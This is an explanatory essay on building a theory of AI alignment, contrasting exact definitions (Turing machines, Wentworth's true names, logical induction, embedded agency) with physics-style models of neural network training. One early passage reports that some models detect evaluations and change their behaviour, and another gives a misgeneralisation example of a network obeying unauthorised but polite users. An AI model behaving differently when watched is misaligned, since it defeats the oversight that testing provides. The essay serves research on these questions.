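# Exact definitions or physics-style models: two ways of building a theory of AI alignment

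## Two ways of building a theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Researchers build theories about it in two styles. Definition-finding means turning an informal notion, such as "goal" or "agent", into an exact mathematical definition. Its practitioners judge a definition by the theorems it supports and the cases it gets right. Physics-style modelling means building simplified quantitative models, each with a stated range of validity, and checking their predictions by experiment. Supporters of the two styles disagree about which one yields knowledge that helps make AI systems safe.

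### What alignment asks of a theory

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many simple units called neurons. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats this arrangement of neurons as a convenient way to specify a flexible set of functions. Adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, determine which function in that set the network computes.

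Training usually starts from random parameters. Gradient descent then lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. At each step, a computer works out which way the loss slopes for every parameter and moves each parameter a little downhill. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the step as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the step size. They point out that an experimenter can record every parameter and every slope. The process is still hard to understand because billions of simple updates interact in complicated ways.

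The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p. It is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.53 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Training a language model to predict text lowers a loss that equals, on average, the KL divergence between the text and the model's predictions, plus a constant that does not depend on the model's parameters.

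Alignment becomes hard when a network has to generalise, that is, to handle inputs it did not see in training. Developers choose the training examples and the loss, but they do not write the function that the network learns. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment techniques, including training on human preference ratings, work by shaping the training data, and so affect a network's inner workings only indirectly. Many different parameter settings can reach the same loss while computing their answers in different ways. Suppose the polite requests in the training data are exactly the ones that come from authorised users. A network that obeys authorised users and a network that obeys polite requests will score equally well in training, but only the second will obey an unauthorised user who asks politely.

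Testing catches some of these differences, but benchmarks sample particular tasks and conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that matter later. A test of what a system can do is weak evidence of when the system will attempt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use. A worse problem is that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

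A theory of alignment should therefore give grounds for believing that a trained system will behave as intended in situations nobody has tested. Some doubt that theory can do this, or that safety requires it to. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider both doubts and answer that a shallow, empirical understanding is not a safe basis for a powerful and dangerous technology.

### Turing's definition of computation

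The classic example of finding an exact definition dates from 1936. Mathematicians already had an informal notion of a mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes it as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to a result in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. This notion is good enough for recognising a method when somebody produces one, but not for proving that no method exists for a given problem. Such a proof has to cover every possible method, and "without insight" doesn't specify exactly what counts as one.

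David Hilbert had asked a question of this kind, known as the *Entscheidungsproblem* or decision problem. He wanted to know whether there is a mechanical method that determines, for any formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the informal notion of a mechanical method with an imaginary machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine what it does next, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing condition. A number is computable if some such machine can write down its digits.

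Turing's main argument for this definition is about a clerk doing sums (in 1936 a "computer" was a person). The clerk can tell only finitely many symbols apart, since among infinitely many some would differ too little to distinguish. The clerk can also take in only a limited stretch of paper at a glance; nobody can see without counting whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Only finitely many states of mind matter, and the work breaks down into steps that each change at most one symbol. A machine with one internal condition for each of the clerk's states of mind can therefore do the same work. Turing acknowledged that arguments of this sort are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition, and for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

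With the definition in place, Turing could prove things about all mechanical methods at once. The central proof runs by contradiction:

1. Turing gives every machine a code number, and supposes that a machine D can tell from any code number whether the machine behind it goes on printing digits for ever.
2. From D he builds a machine H, which works through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and puts each one to D. When D approves a number, and it is the k-th number to pass, H computes the k-th digit of that machine's output and prints it.
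3. H itself must go on printing for ever, because D always answers and every digit that H needs eventually arrives. So D has to approve H's own code number.
4. When H reaches its own number, it has to find the next digit of its own output by rerunning its work up to that very point, where the same instruction meets it again. It never prints the digit. That contradicts step 3, so D cannot exist.

A further argument shows that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. Turing then wrote, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A machine that solved Hilbert's problem could be used to determine whether any given machine prints a 0, so no such machine exists. If Turing's definition is right, no one will ever invent any other procedure that solves the problem.

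Much of the confidence in Turing's definition came from its agreement with others. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a very different one, based on repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing outlined a proof that the two pick out the same class. Later definitions, using register machines and several other formalisms, also picked out that class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and changed his mind only after seeing Turing's. Emil Post complained that Church had presented a working hypothesis as a definition, which hid the need to keep verifying it. Post had a point, because no theorem can establish that an exact notion matches an informal one.

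### The pendulum

The pendulum is a small example of physics-style modelling. The textbook formula for the time of one full swing is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Physicists derive this formula by replacing the sine of the angle in the equation of motion with the angle itself, which is nearly correct when the angle is small. The formula gives the same time for every amplitude (the largest angle from the vertical), although wide swings actually take longer than narrow ones.

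Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, give the first correction, which Bernoulli found in 1749: T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), with the amplitude θ₀ in radians. For a swing of 20 degrees (0.349 radians) to either side, the correction is 0.349²/16 ≈ 0.0076. The simple formula therefore gives a period about 0.8% too short, and a clock that relied on it would lose some eleven minutes a day. The error passes 0.1% at 7 degrees and 0.5% at 16 degrees, and reaches 15.3% at 90 degrees. Bernoulli's correction keeps the error within 0.1% up to about 41 degrees.

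This is a controlled approximation, meaning one whose error a researcher can estimate and reduce by a known step. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (Gatland, 2007) shows how to do both. The exact period is an infinite sum, T/T₀ = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …, where x is the sine of half the amplitude. (For small swings x is close to θ₀/2, so the x²/4 term gives Bernoulli's coefficient of 1/16.) Every term is positive, so stopping early gives an answer that is too low, while enlarging the last term by a fixed rule gives one that is too high. At 90 degrees, stopping at x⁴ puts the ratio between 1.160 and 1.195, and one more term narrows that to between 1.172 and 1.185. A researcher can calculate these limits on the error without knowing the exact value, which is 1.180.

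The pendulum in these formulas is a toy model, a deliberately simplified system that keeps one feature of interest and that a theorist can analyse fully. It is a point weight on a weightless rod in a vacuum. It also illustrates an effective theory, which describes a system at one scale and leaves out finer detail that hardly affects that scale, such as the atoms in the weight. The model also omits air resistance, which Lima and Arun found had pulled measurements at wide swings away from the exact curve. To reduce this effect, they hung a slim lead weight on 1.5 metres of sewing thread. They timed its passes through a laser beam and got data that lay closer to the theory.

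Corrections of this kind work where behaviour changes gradually. Some systems also have phase transitions, abrupt changes in their overall state as some quantity varies smoothly. A slowly heated iron magnet loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. Its net magnetisation is the order parameter, the summary number whose change marks the transition. Neural network theorists borrow both terms to describe sudden shifts in a network's behaviour during training or as the amount of data grows.

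### What counts as success

The two approaches are not distinguished by how much mathematics they use. Gatland's bounds are theorems, while Turing's case for his definition rests on observations about clerks. A researcher's training doesn't determine the approach either. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician, is writing a series with Greenspan on what quantum field theory could offer a science of AI, as Greenspan (2025) describes in *Is AI Physical?*. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob remembers mathematical friends who rejected basic, experimentally confirmed physics because nobody had rigorously proved it. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, places physics somewhere between mathematics and AI research in its demand for rigour.

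The two styles differ in what they count as success, most clearly in how they treat exceptions. A single procedure that everyone accepted as mechanical but no Turing machine could carry out would show that Turing's definition was wrong. The pendulum formula is off by 15.3% at 90 degrees, but physicists keep it because they know to use it for small swings. Simon and colleagues, who hope for a physics-like theory of neural networks, say they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. A physics-style model fails when its predictions are wrong inside its stated range, and it is of little use for safety if nobody can say where that range ends.

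An average-case claim describes what typically happens under a given distribution of cases, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every case in a stated class, including rare or adversarial ones. The pendulum example illustrates both. If starting angles are spread evenly between 0 and 15 degrees, the simple formula underestimates the period by about 0.14% on average. The error is at most 0.43% for any starting angle in that range. No such guarantee is possible for a pendulum on a rigid rod that may start from any angle, because the true period grows without limit as the starting point nears the upright.

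Simon and colleagues report that the emerging theory of neural networks favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. One reason is that worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic. Vaintrob notes that theory often allows for exponentially long waits or exponentially large errors in complex systems that in practice behave well in reasonable time. But the failure that alignment researchers fear may be a rare case or one that an adversary picks on purpose, and average-case predictions give little information about either.

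Several disagreements follow from this, and the oldest is whether Turing's success can be repeated. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, takes it as the pattern for research into exact concepts of agency. He argues that once theorists had the right definition of computation, they could make progress without checking it against reality again. A commenter on the post replied that computation may be an exception, since many other concepts have resisted exact treatment. It would be strong evidence for Altair's view if rival definitions of "agent" or "goal" converged on one class, as the definitions of computation did.

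A different doubt about physics-style modelling is whether its approximations stay accurate under optimisation. Unlike someone choosing a pendulum's starting angle, who has no reason to look for angles where the formula fails, a training process that searches for high scores on an approximate measure can end up in just those cases where the approximation is bad.

A further question is what either style has delivered on real trained networks, rather than on examples such as clerks and pendulums. AI systems that prove theorems and run experiments affect both styles because they reduce the work each requires. A computer can check every line of the argument from Turing's definition to his theorem, but it cannot check in the same way that the definition captures what people meant by a mechanical method. While that step still depends on human judgement, it is not obvious how much it helps to make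 proofs easier to produce.

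## The case for finding exact definitions first

Agent foundations research seeks exact concepts for describing agents, such as goals, beliefs, optimisation and trust. Many researchers in the field believe that alignment research won't make much progress until someone finds these concepts. They ask, for example, what it means for one part of the world to optimise another, and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself.

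### Wentworth's argument for true names

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to explain to newcomers why such questions matter. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starts from a plan that he calls obvious and stupid. People label plans and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. His argument then goes as follows:

1. The plan has two faults. Where people mistake something bad for something good, training rewards the AI for the mistake. The AI may also earn its good labels through habits that stop matching people's wishes in new surroundings. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans went on to use condoms.
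2. Both faults look harmless at first, because most things that look good to people are good. Looking good is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want.
3. Proxies break when somebody optimises hard for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory whose planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, and got tiny useless nails. They switched to rewarding weight and got lumps of steel.
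4. A powerful AI would optimise much harder than a nail factory. Alignment therefore needs formulations of concepts that still fit when something optimises strongly for them. Wentworth calls these true names.
5. Some concepts do have true names, so the search is not hopeless.

He supports the last step with an example from security. Engineers building a device that leaks a faint radio signal arrange for the signal to have zero correlation with the secret data inside. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so an adversary can still recover data from more complicated statistics.

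For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be X². The averages of X and XY are both zero, so the correlation between X and Y is zero. But an eavesdropper who sees that Y is 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees that Y is 1 knows that X is either −1 or 1. Seeing Y therefore raises the eavesdropper's chance of guessing X correctly from one in three to two in three.

Mutual information does register the leak. It is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of two quantities and the one they would have if they were independent:

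I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The pair (0, 0) has probability 1/3, compared with 1/9 if X and Y were independent, and adds ⅓ log₂ 3 to the sum. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/3, compared with 2/9, and each add ⅓ log₂ 1.5. The total is 0.918 bits, out of the 1.585 bits needed to specify X. If the mutual information were zero, every ratio in the sum would be 1 and seeing Y would not change the odds on X, so no adversary, however clever or well equipped, could learn anything about X from Y.

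One reader of the post noted that a signal that is harmless alone can reveal the key when combined with other information. Suppose the key is one random bit, the device's electricity use is another, and the radio signal is 1 when the two differ. The signal has zero mutual information with the key, but anyone who also reads the electricity meter can work out the key. Another reader objected that no finite set of measurements can establish that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth answered that engineers can design a device so that they can prove it, just as programmers write programs they know will halt even though no method settles the question for all programs. He also tolerates small errors, provided the proxy stays close to the real goal everywhere. The reader replied that people know physical devices only from samples. That seems right, and it limits the usefulness of a true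 name, which gives engineers the correct thing to prove about their model of the device but doesn't ensure that the model includes every channel.

Wentworth originally described a true name as a sufficiently precise formulation. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, wrote in the comments that precision is not what matters. In one sense, precision is the opposite of generality, and true names are general. He thought robustness to optimisation was much closer, but probably a consequence of having a true name, so defining true names by it would be like defining inertia as robustness to being pushed. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that the definition was still not quite there. The correction is important because an exact formula can still be a bad proxy, as with zero correlation, which is just as precise as zero mutual information.

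For alignment, Wentworth wants the true name of human values, or of something that could stand in for them, such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it). He also wants true names for "optimiser" and "goal", so that researchers could inspect a trained system for a goal nobody intended. Finding these true names leads to other concepts that need defining. When a reader asked how, Wentworth imagined a philosopher who says that Alice and Bob both want an apple. To write that down exactly, a theorist might give each of them a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The function's inputs are presumably variables in Alice's or Bob's model of the world, so the theorist also has to say what makes one of those variables correspond to an actual apple.

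Wentworth concedes that people have sometimes succeeded without true names. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either, and the one-time pad (a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message) looked secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong, repeatedly, and that with a powerful AI they might not discover their mistakes until too late. This is a fair argument for wanting true names, but it doesn't show that the needed ones exist. Although mutual information refutes the claim that every formulation is an imperfect proxy, it is only one concept, and a much simpler one than "human values". Natural latents and condensation, two proposed definitions of what a concept is, are attempts to narrow the gap between the two.

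### How to test a definition by proof

Theorists can test a definition without experiments in several ways. They can list in advance the properties it should have (its desiderata) and try to prove that it has them. They can look for cases where it gives an absurd answer. They can also check whether independent attempts produce equivalent definitions, as happened with computation. The best example in agent foundations is a definition of good reasoning in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

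It deals with uncertainty about things a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian reasoner, unlike any person or computer, would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation.

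Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata for reasoners with limited time, several of which go back to the 1950s and 1960s. For example, a good reasoner should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, and should not be certain of anything without proof. No such reasoner can satisfy all 17. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approach beliefs that are even weakly consistent, avoid certainty without proof, and come to accept every true generalisation as the examples accumulate. Like a failed experiment, this kind of result can rule out a proposal. It had already ruled out an attractive one by showing that it has no computable approximation.

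Their own definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, using computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings have a value in each possible world that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

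Each proof constructs a hypothetical trader. Suppose the price of some sentence kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60 cents forever. A trader that starts buying below 45 cents, holds at most one share, and starts selling above 55 cents would make at least 10 cents on each round trip. Its profit would grow without limit while its risk stayed small, so a logical inductor's prices must settle down.

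Or suppose the price of a sentence that cannot be disproved sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. There is always some possible world in which all of these shares pay out, so the possible profit again has no limit. A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain that a sentence is false unless a disproof exists.

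The definition needs a special rule for self-referential sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, so the definition requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues merges all the traders into one and finds such prices for it.

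"Logical Induction" designs its algorithm to meet only two of its desiderata, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten more followed as theorems. This is good evidence for the definition, because other people had proposed most of the ten for their own reasons, and an arbitrary definition would be unlikely to satisfy them all. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had started from a different idea and reached the same class of reasoners.

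The definition is also far from a practical system. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and that there is no computable bound on how long they take to reach good beliefs. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a logical inductor could be wrong about nearly everything for its first billion days. The theorems give a worst-case guarantee that covers every efficient trader, but only in the long run.

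Mathematicians also questioned whether the definition covers the cases they care about. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the result to them, and in the comments the philosopher David Corfield pointed out that mathematicians often trust a conjecture because of an analogy with another field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy expressible as two efficiently generated lists of claims that tend to be true together. Mike Shulman was not sure that many real analogies fit that form, and no theorem could settle the question, as with Turing's clerks.

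### Embedded agents and learning agents

Reasoning about logic is only one part of being an agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the other parts using two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He is outside the game, can hold every possible version of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Existing theory describes players like Alexei well. For instance, Marcus Hutter's model AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers.

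Demski and Garrabrant's example agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. They ask how she can choose between actions, model a world that won't fit in her head, build a smarter successor she can trust, and keep her own parts from working against her.

Much of their survey consists of counterexamples, and the five-and-ten problem is the neatest. An agent can take and keep either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Most people would expect it to end up with $10.

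Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. Every step of this argument is valid, so the fault is in the agent's definition of "the best action", even though that definition looks natural.

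Demski and Garrabrant do not expect a real AI to lose money in this way. They worry that people have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that future developers will build powerful systems while still confused. They compare the research to science rather than engineering, and say they follow curiosity more than a list of safety requirements. This gives outsiders little basis for judging whether the work is succeeding.

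Vanessa Kosoy's programme has a more definite aim, which Kosoy describes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* as formally proving that alignment protocols work under clear, well-defined assumptions. One candidate protocol is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy (2023) presents in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as a hypothetical way to make an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

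The mathematics comes from learning theory. A standard measure is regret, the amount a learner loses compared with someone who knew the environment from the start. Theorists look for a worst-case guarantee that regret stays small in every environment of some class. They usually have to assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, and for Emmy it never is. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces a framework that grew out of Kosoy's agenda and drops this assumption. A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents, and a bet that pays $1 on tails at the same amount.

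Some of this work now appears in ordinary academic venues, including Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory listed in its *Conference Program*. The harder question is what to assume about the environment. Learning is much easier to guarantee if there are no traps, meaning mistakes the learner can never recover from. But irreversible mistakes are what people fear most from powerful AI, so a proof that assumed there were none would miss the main danger.

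### Altair and the use of experiments

Wentworth's test for a true name calls for empirical confirmation as well as proof. Altair took a more extreme position in August 2025, saying he found it hard to see how an experiment would help. He described agent foundations as an attempt to understand something real using almost entirely mathematical methods, which makes it different from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems.

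One of his reasons is that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. He also thinks that current AI models don't show the phenomenon, and that researchers already have the information they need. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience could not pin down the theory of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and have to work out what follows from them.

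The longest reply to Altair's post came from an anonymous commenter who thought this approach made it easy to fool oneself. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a huge number of similar-looking ones don't, and only testing against data can tell them apart. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that theorists already have agents to study, namely humans and today's AI models, and saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about anything more powerful if it can't tell us anything about these. The commenter also quoted Richard Ngo, a researcher who had warned against reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics. Ngo then wrote in the thread that he had changed his position dramatically.

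Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes energies far beyond any experiment. He said agent foundations is similarly untestable because it studies idealised superintelligences. Altair called this a misconception. He wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and by "experiments" he had meant things like running neural-network code. But after more than three years he had no theory definite enough to test, and he expected it might take several more years. Showell said he would like to see the predictions when they came.

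Altair agrees with the critics that the theory must eventually be tested against evidence, but they disagree about how long that can wait. The critics have the stronger argument. Until the theory is tested, theorems can show that a definition is coherent, as they did for logical induction, but they can't show that it describes the systems people are building. Some tests are also possible already. Cole Wyeth reported in the same thread that ideas from the theory of ideal prediction had led him to expect language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from a theoretical "universal" distribution, and an experiment apparently supported this. He called the connection very loose, but it is a prediction from this style of theory that can be checked on an existing model.

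### What the historical cases show

Both sides appealed to history, and some of the examples support the opposite side from the one that cited them.

Turing studied computation to solve Hilbert's decision problem, and the practical work came later, as two commenters pointed out after Altair wrote that Turing's aim was to build better computers. His work still shows that a person can find an exact definition of something real by thinking. But Turing could test his definition by solving a precisely stated problem. Agent foundations has no such problem, and the closest thing it has is a list of desiderata.

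The theory of quantum computing is a better precedent for Altair. Peter Shor published his method for factoring large numbers in 1994, years before anyone had a machine that could run even a tiny example. He could do this because quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades, specifies how such a machine would behave. The rules for training a neural network are just as well known, but nobody can yet derive from them what a large network will learn, so they help a theorist much less.

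Altair also cited cosmology and nuclear physics, but these examples support the physics-style approach. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, but they regularly check their models against observations. Before the first nuclear reactor ran in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group had built some thirty smaller piles of graphite and uranium to measure how neutrons multiplied in them. Later predictions were sometimes wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

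Another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The list is a good answer to the claim that such thinking almost always fails, though it doesn't give a success rate. The anonymous commenter replied that those ideas lasted because experiments later refined them and eliminated their rivals. String theory is a poor match for agent foundations in one respect, because nobody can build an accelerator that reaches the energies it describes, whereas anyone can question a language model for a few cents.

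Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to Altair, said that nobody knows yet which precedent applies. The theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, in which case whiteboards and proof-checking software could be enough, or it might turn out like the study of complex systems. Biologists, for example, found by measurement that an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass, and theorists derived the rule only decades later, from how blood vessels and similar networks branch. If agency is more like metabolism than computation, somebody will have to find the regularities before anyone knows what to define.

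## The case for modelling as physicists do

Physics-style researchers think the search for regularities in neural networks is already going well. In a paper published in April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues call the emerging theory learning mechanics. They compare it to classical and statistical mechanics because it describes how a network's parameters move during training. They look for measurable quantities in a network that obey simple laws, rather than starting by asking what a goal or an agent is.

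### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues start from an advantage that few sciences have. Experimenters know a network's training rule and can record every parameter. A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and Newton had to infer the law of gravity from how planets and falling bodies move. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not hidden information. Small changes in the settings can alter the outcome, and nobody has a simple description of the training data, even though anyone with access can read it.

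Physicists have coped with this kind of complexity before. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and nobody tracks them, yet its pressure, volume and temperature obey PV = nRT to a good approximation. Theorists derive that law for infinitely many particles, and it works for ordinary amounts of gas. Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that networks allow similar treatment:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and the solutions show behaviour that also appears in realistic ones.
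- Networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinitely many neurons per layer.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. The loss on new data, for example, falls as a power of the network's size.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different training settings, so developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one.
- Networks built in different ways often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

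One of the simple laws takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that along some direction the loss is ½sx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and s is the curvature. The slope is sx, so a step of gradient descent with step size η moves x to (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and x shrinks towards zero. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and x swings back and forth, getting further from zero each time. The boundary between the two cases is s = 2/η, here 20.

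When experimenters trained real networks using the whole training set for each step, the largest curvature climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there, across several network designs and step sizes η. Theorists later explained why training does not diverge at this boundary. The loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, and as the parameters oscillate, they are pushed towards flatter regions. Calculations based on this explanation closely match the paths that parameters take in experiments. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature of realistic networks initially climbs.

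This is a good example of the method, because the explanation made numerical predictions that could have been wrong. But it also shows how far the theory is from answering questions about safety, since someone who knows the curvature of a network's loss still knows very little about what the network will do. The evidence for universality also has a weakness, because the apparent similarity between networks' internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it, according to recent work that Simon and colleagues cite.

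They set seven desiderata for a mature theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the training rule and eventually explaining its own interim assumptions. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough for simple experiments to check every major claim. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final parameters in a single picture, but not in full detail, since a theory as complex as the system it describes would be no use. It should also be intuitive, and useful in practice, which for them includes giving AI safety work a rigorous foundation. Finally, it should be humble, with a clear statement of where it breaks down. Unlike the desiderata for logical induction, which a theorem could establish, most of these can be checked only through experiments and practical use.

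The preference for average-case predictions over worst-case bounds comes from experience with older learning theory, whose guarantees are far too pessimistic for neural networks. In a well-known experiment from 2016, researchers gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned to reproduce the labels. On new images, such a network can only guess. A guarantee based only on a network's size and training score has to hold for random labels too, so it can't be any better than guessing for correctly labelled images. To predict how well a network will do, a theorist has to assume something about the data.

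### Renormalisation

A theory that leaves out most details needs a way to determine which ones matter. Physicists do this with renormalisation, which tracks how the description of a system changes as they zoom out.

Imagine a long row of small magnets, each pointing up or down and influenced only by its two neighbours. Let c be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. Magnets two places apart then have a correlation of c², so removing every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind, with c² in place of c. If c starts at 0.9, repeating this gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. A row that starts at 0.99 takes three or four more steps to reach the same point.

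Nearly all such rows therefore look like independent magnets from far enough away, whatever the original value of c. Physicists call this endpoint a fixed point because zooming out further doesn't change it. Magnets arranged in a sheet or a block have another fixed point, with patches of agreement of every size. It describes the material at the temperature where its magnetism disappears. Very different systems can share a fixed point. This is how physicists explain universality, the appearance of the same large-scale behaviour in systems that differ in detail. Greenspan's example is a simple model of magnets that also describes a phase transition in water.

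Renormalisation began as a fix for quantum theory. When physicists added up the effects of interactions at every scale, however small, they kept getting infinite answers for quantities that experimenters had found to be finite. They learned to cut the sum off at some smallest distance and to set the theory's few adjustable numbers by measurement.

Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob think the method suits neural networks. In *Renormalization Redux* (2025), they observe that researchers who study the insides of networks increasingly find something less like an exact program than a big collection of shallow rules of thumb that interact partly at random. Physicists developed field theory, which uses renormalisation, for systems with many interacting parts. Theorists also have a natural starting point in one limit of infinite width, where the neurons stop interacting, and can then add the interactions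 back as a series of corrections. Finally, a network's layers seem to do some zooming out themselves. In an image classifier, early layers detect curves and later ones combine them into detectors for things like cats.

A reader of the post asked whether this would work for something as varied as an animal. If researchers had chemical readings from every point in a tiger's body, but in shuffled order, could they distinguish one tissue from another, or only describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics? Vaintrob replied that physics has a good record with this sort of problem in semiconductors. Physicists first find a background theory for a regular crystal. To understand what happens near an impurity, they then treat the closest few impurities individually and average the distant ones into noise. Vaintrob's "big hope" is to explain a particular behaviour of a network in the same way, as a few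 specific circuits (groups of neurons that do an identifiable job) on top of a statistical background.

It is still only a hope. Nobody has settled what "close" should mean inside a network, whereas its meaning in a crystal is clear. Greenspan and Vaintrob count at least three scales that matter (the width, the depth and some scale in the data) and are not sure how these scales are related. They cite one promising experiment, but it used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits simple enough to learn from correlations alone, and they doubt that its results will carry over to models that learn richer features. Greenspan has also cautioned that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, and that their tricks may work in physics only because the rest of physics supports them.

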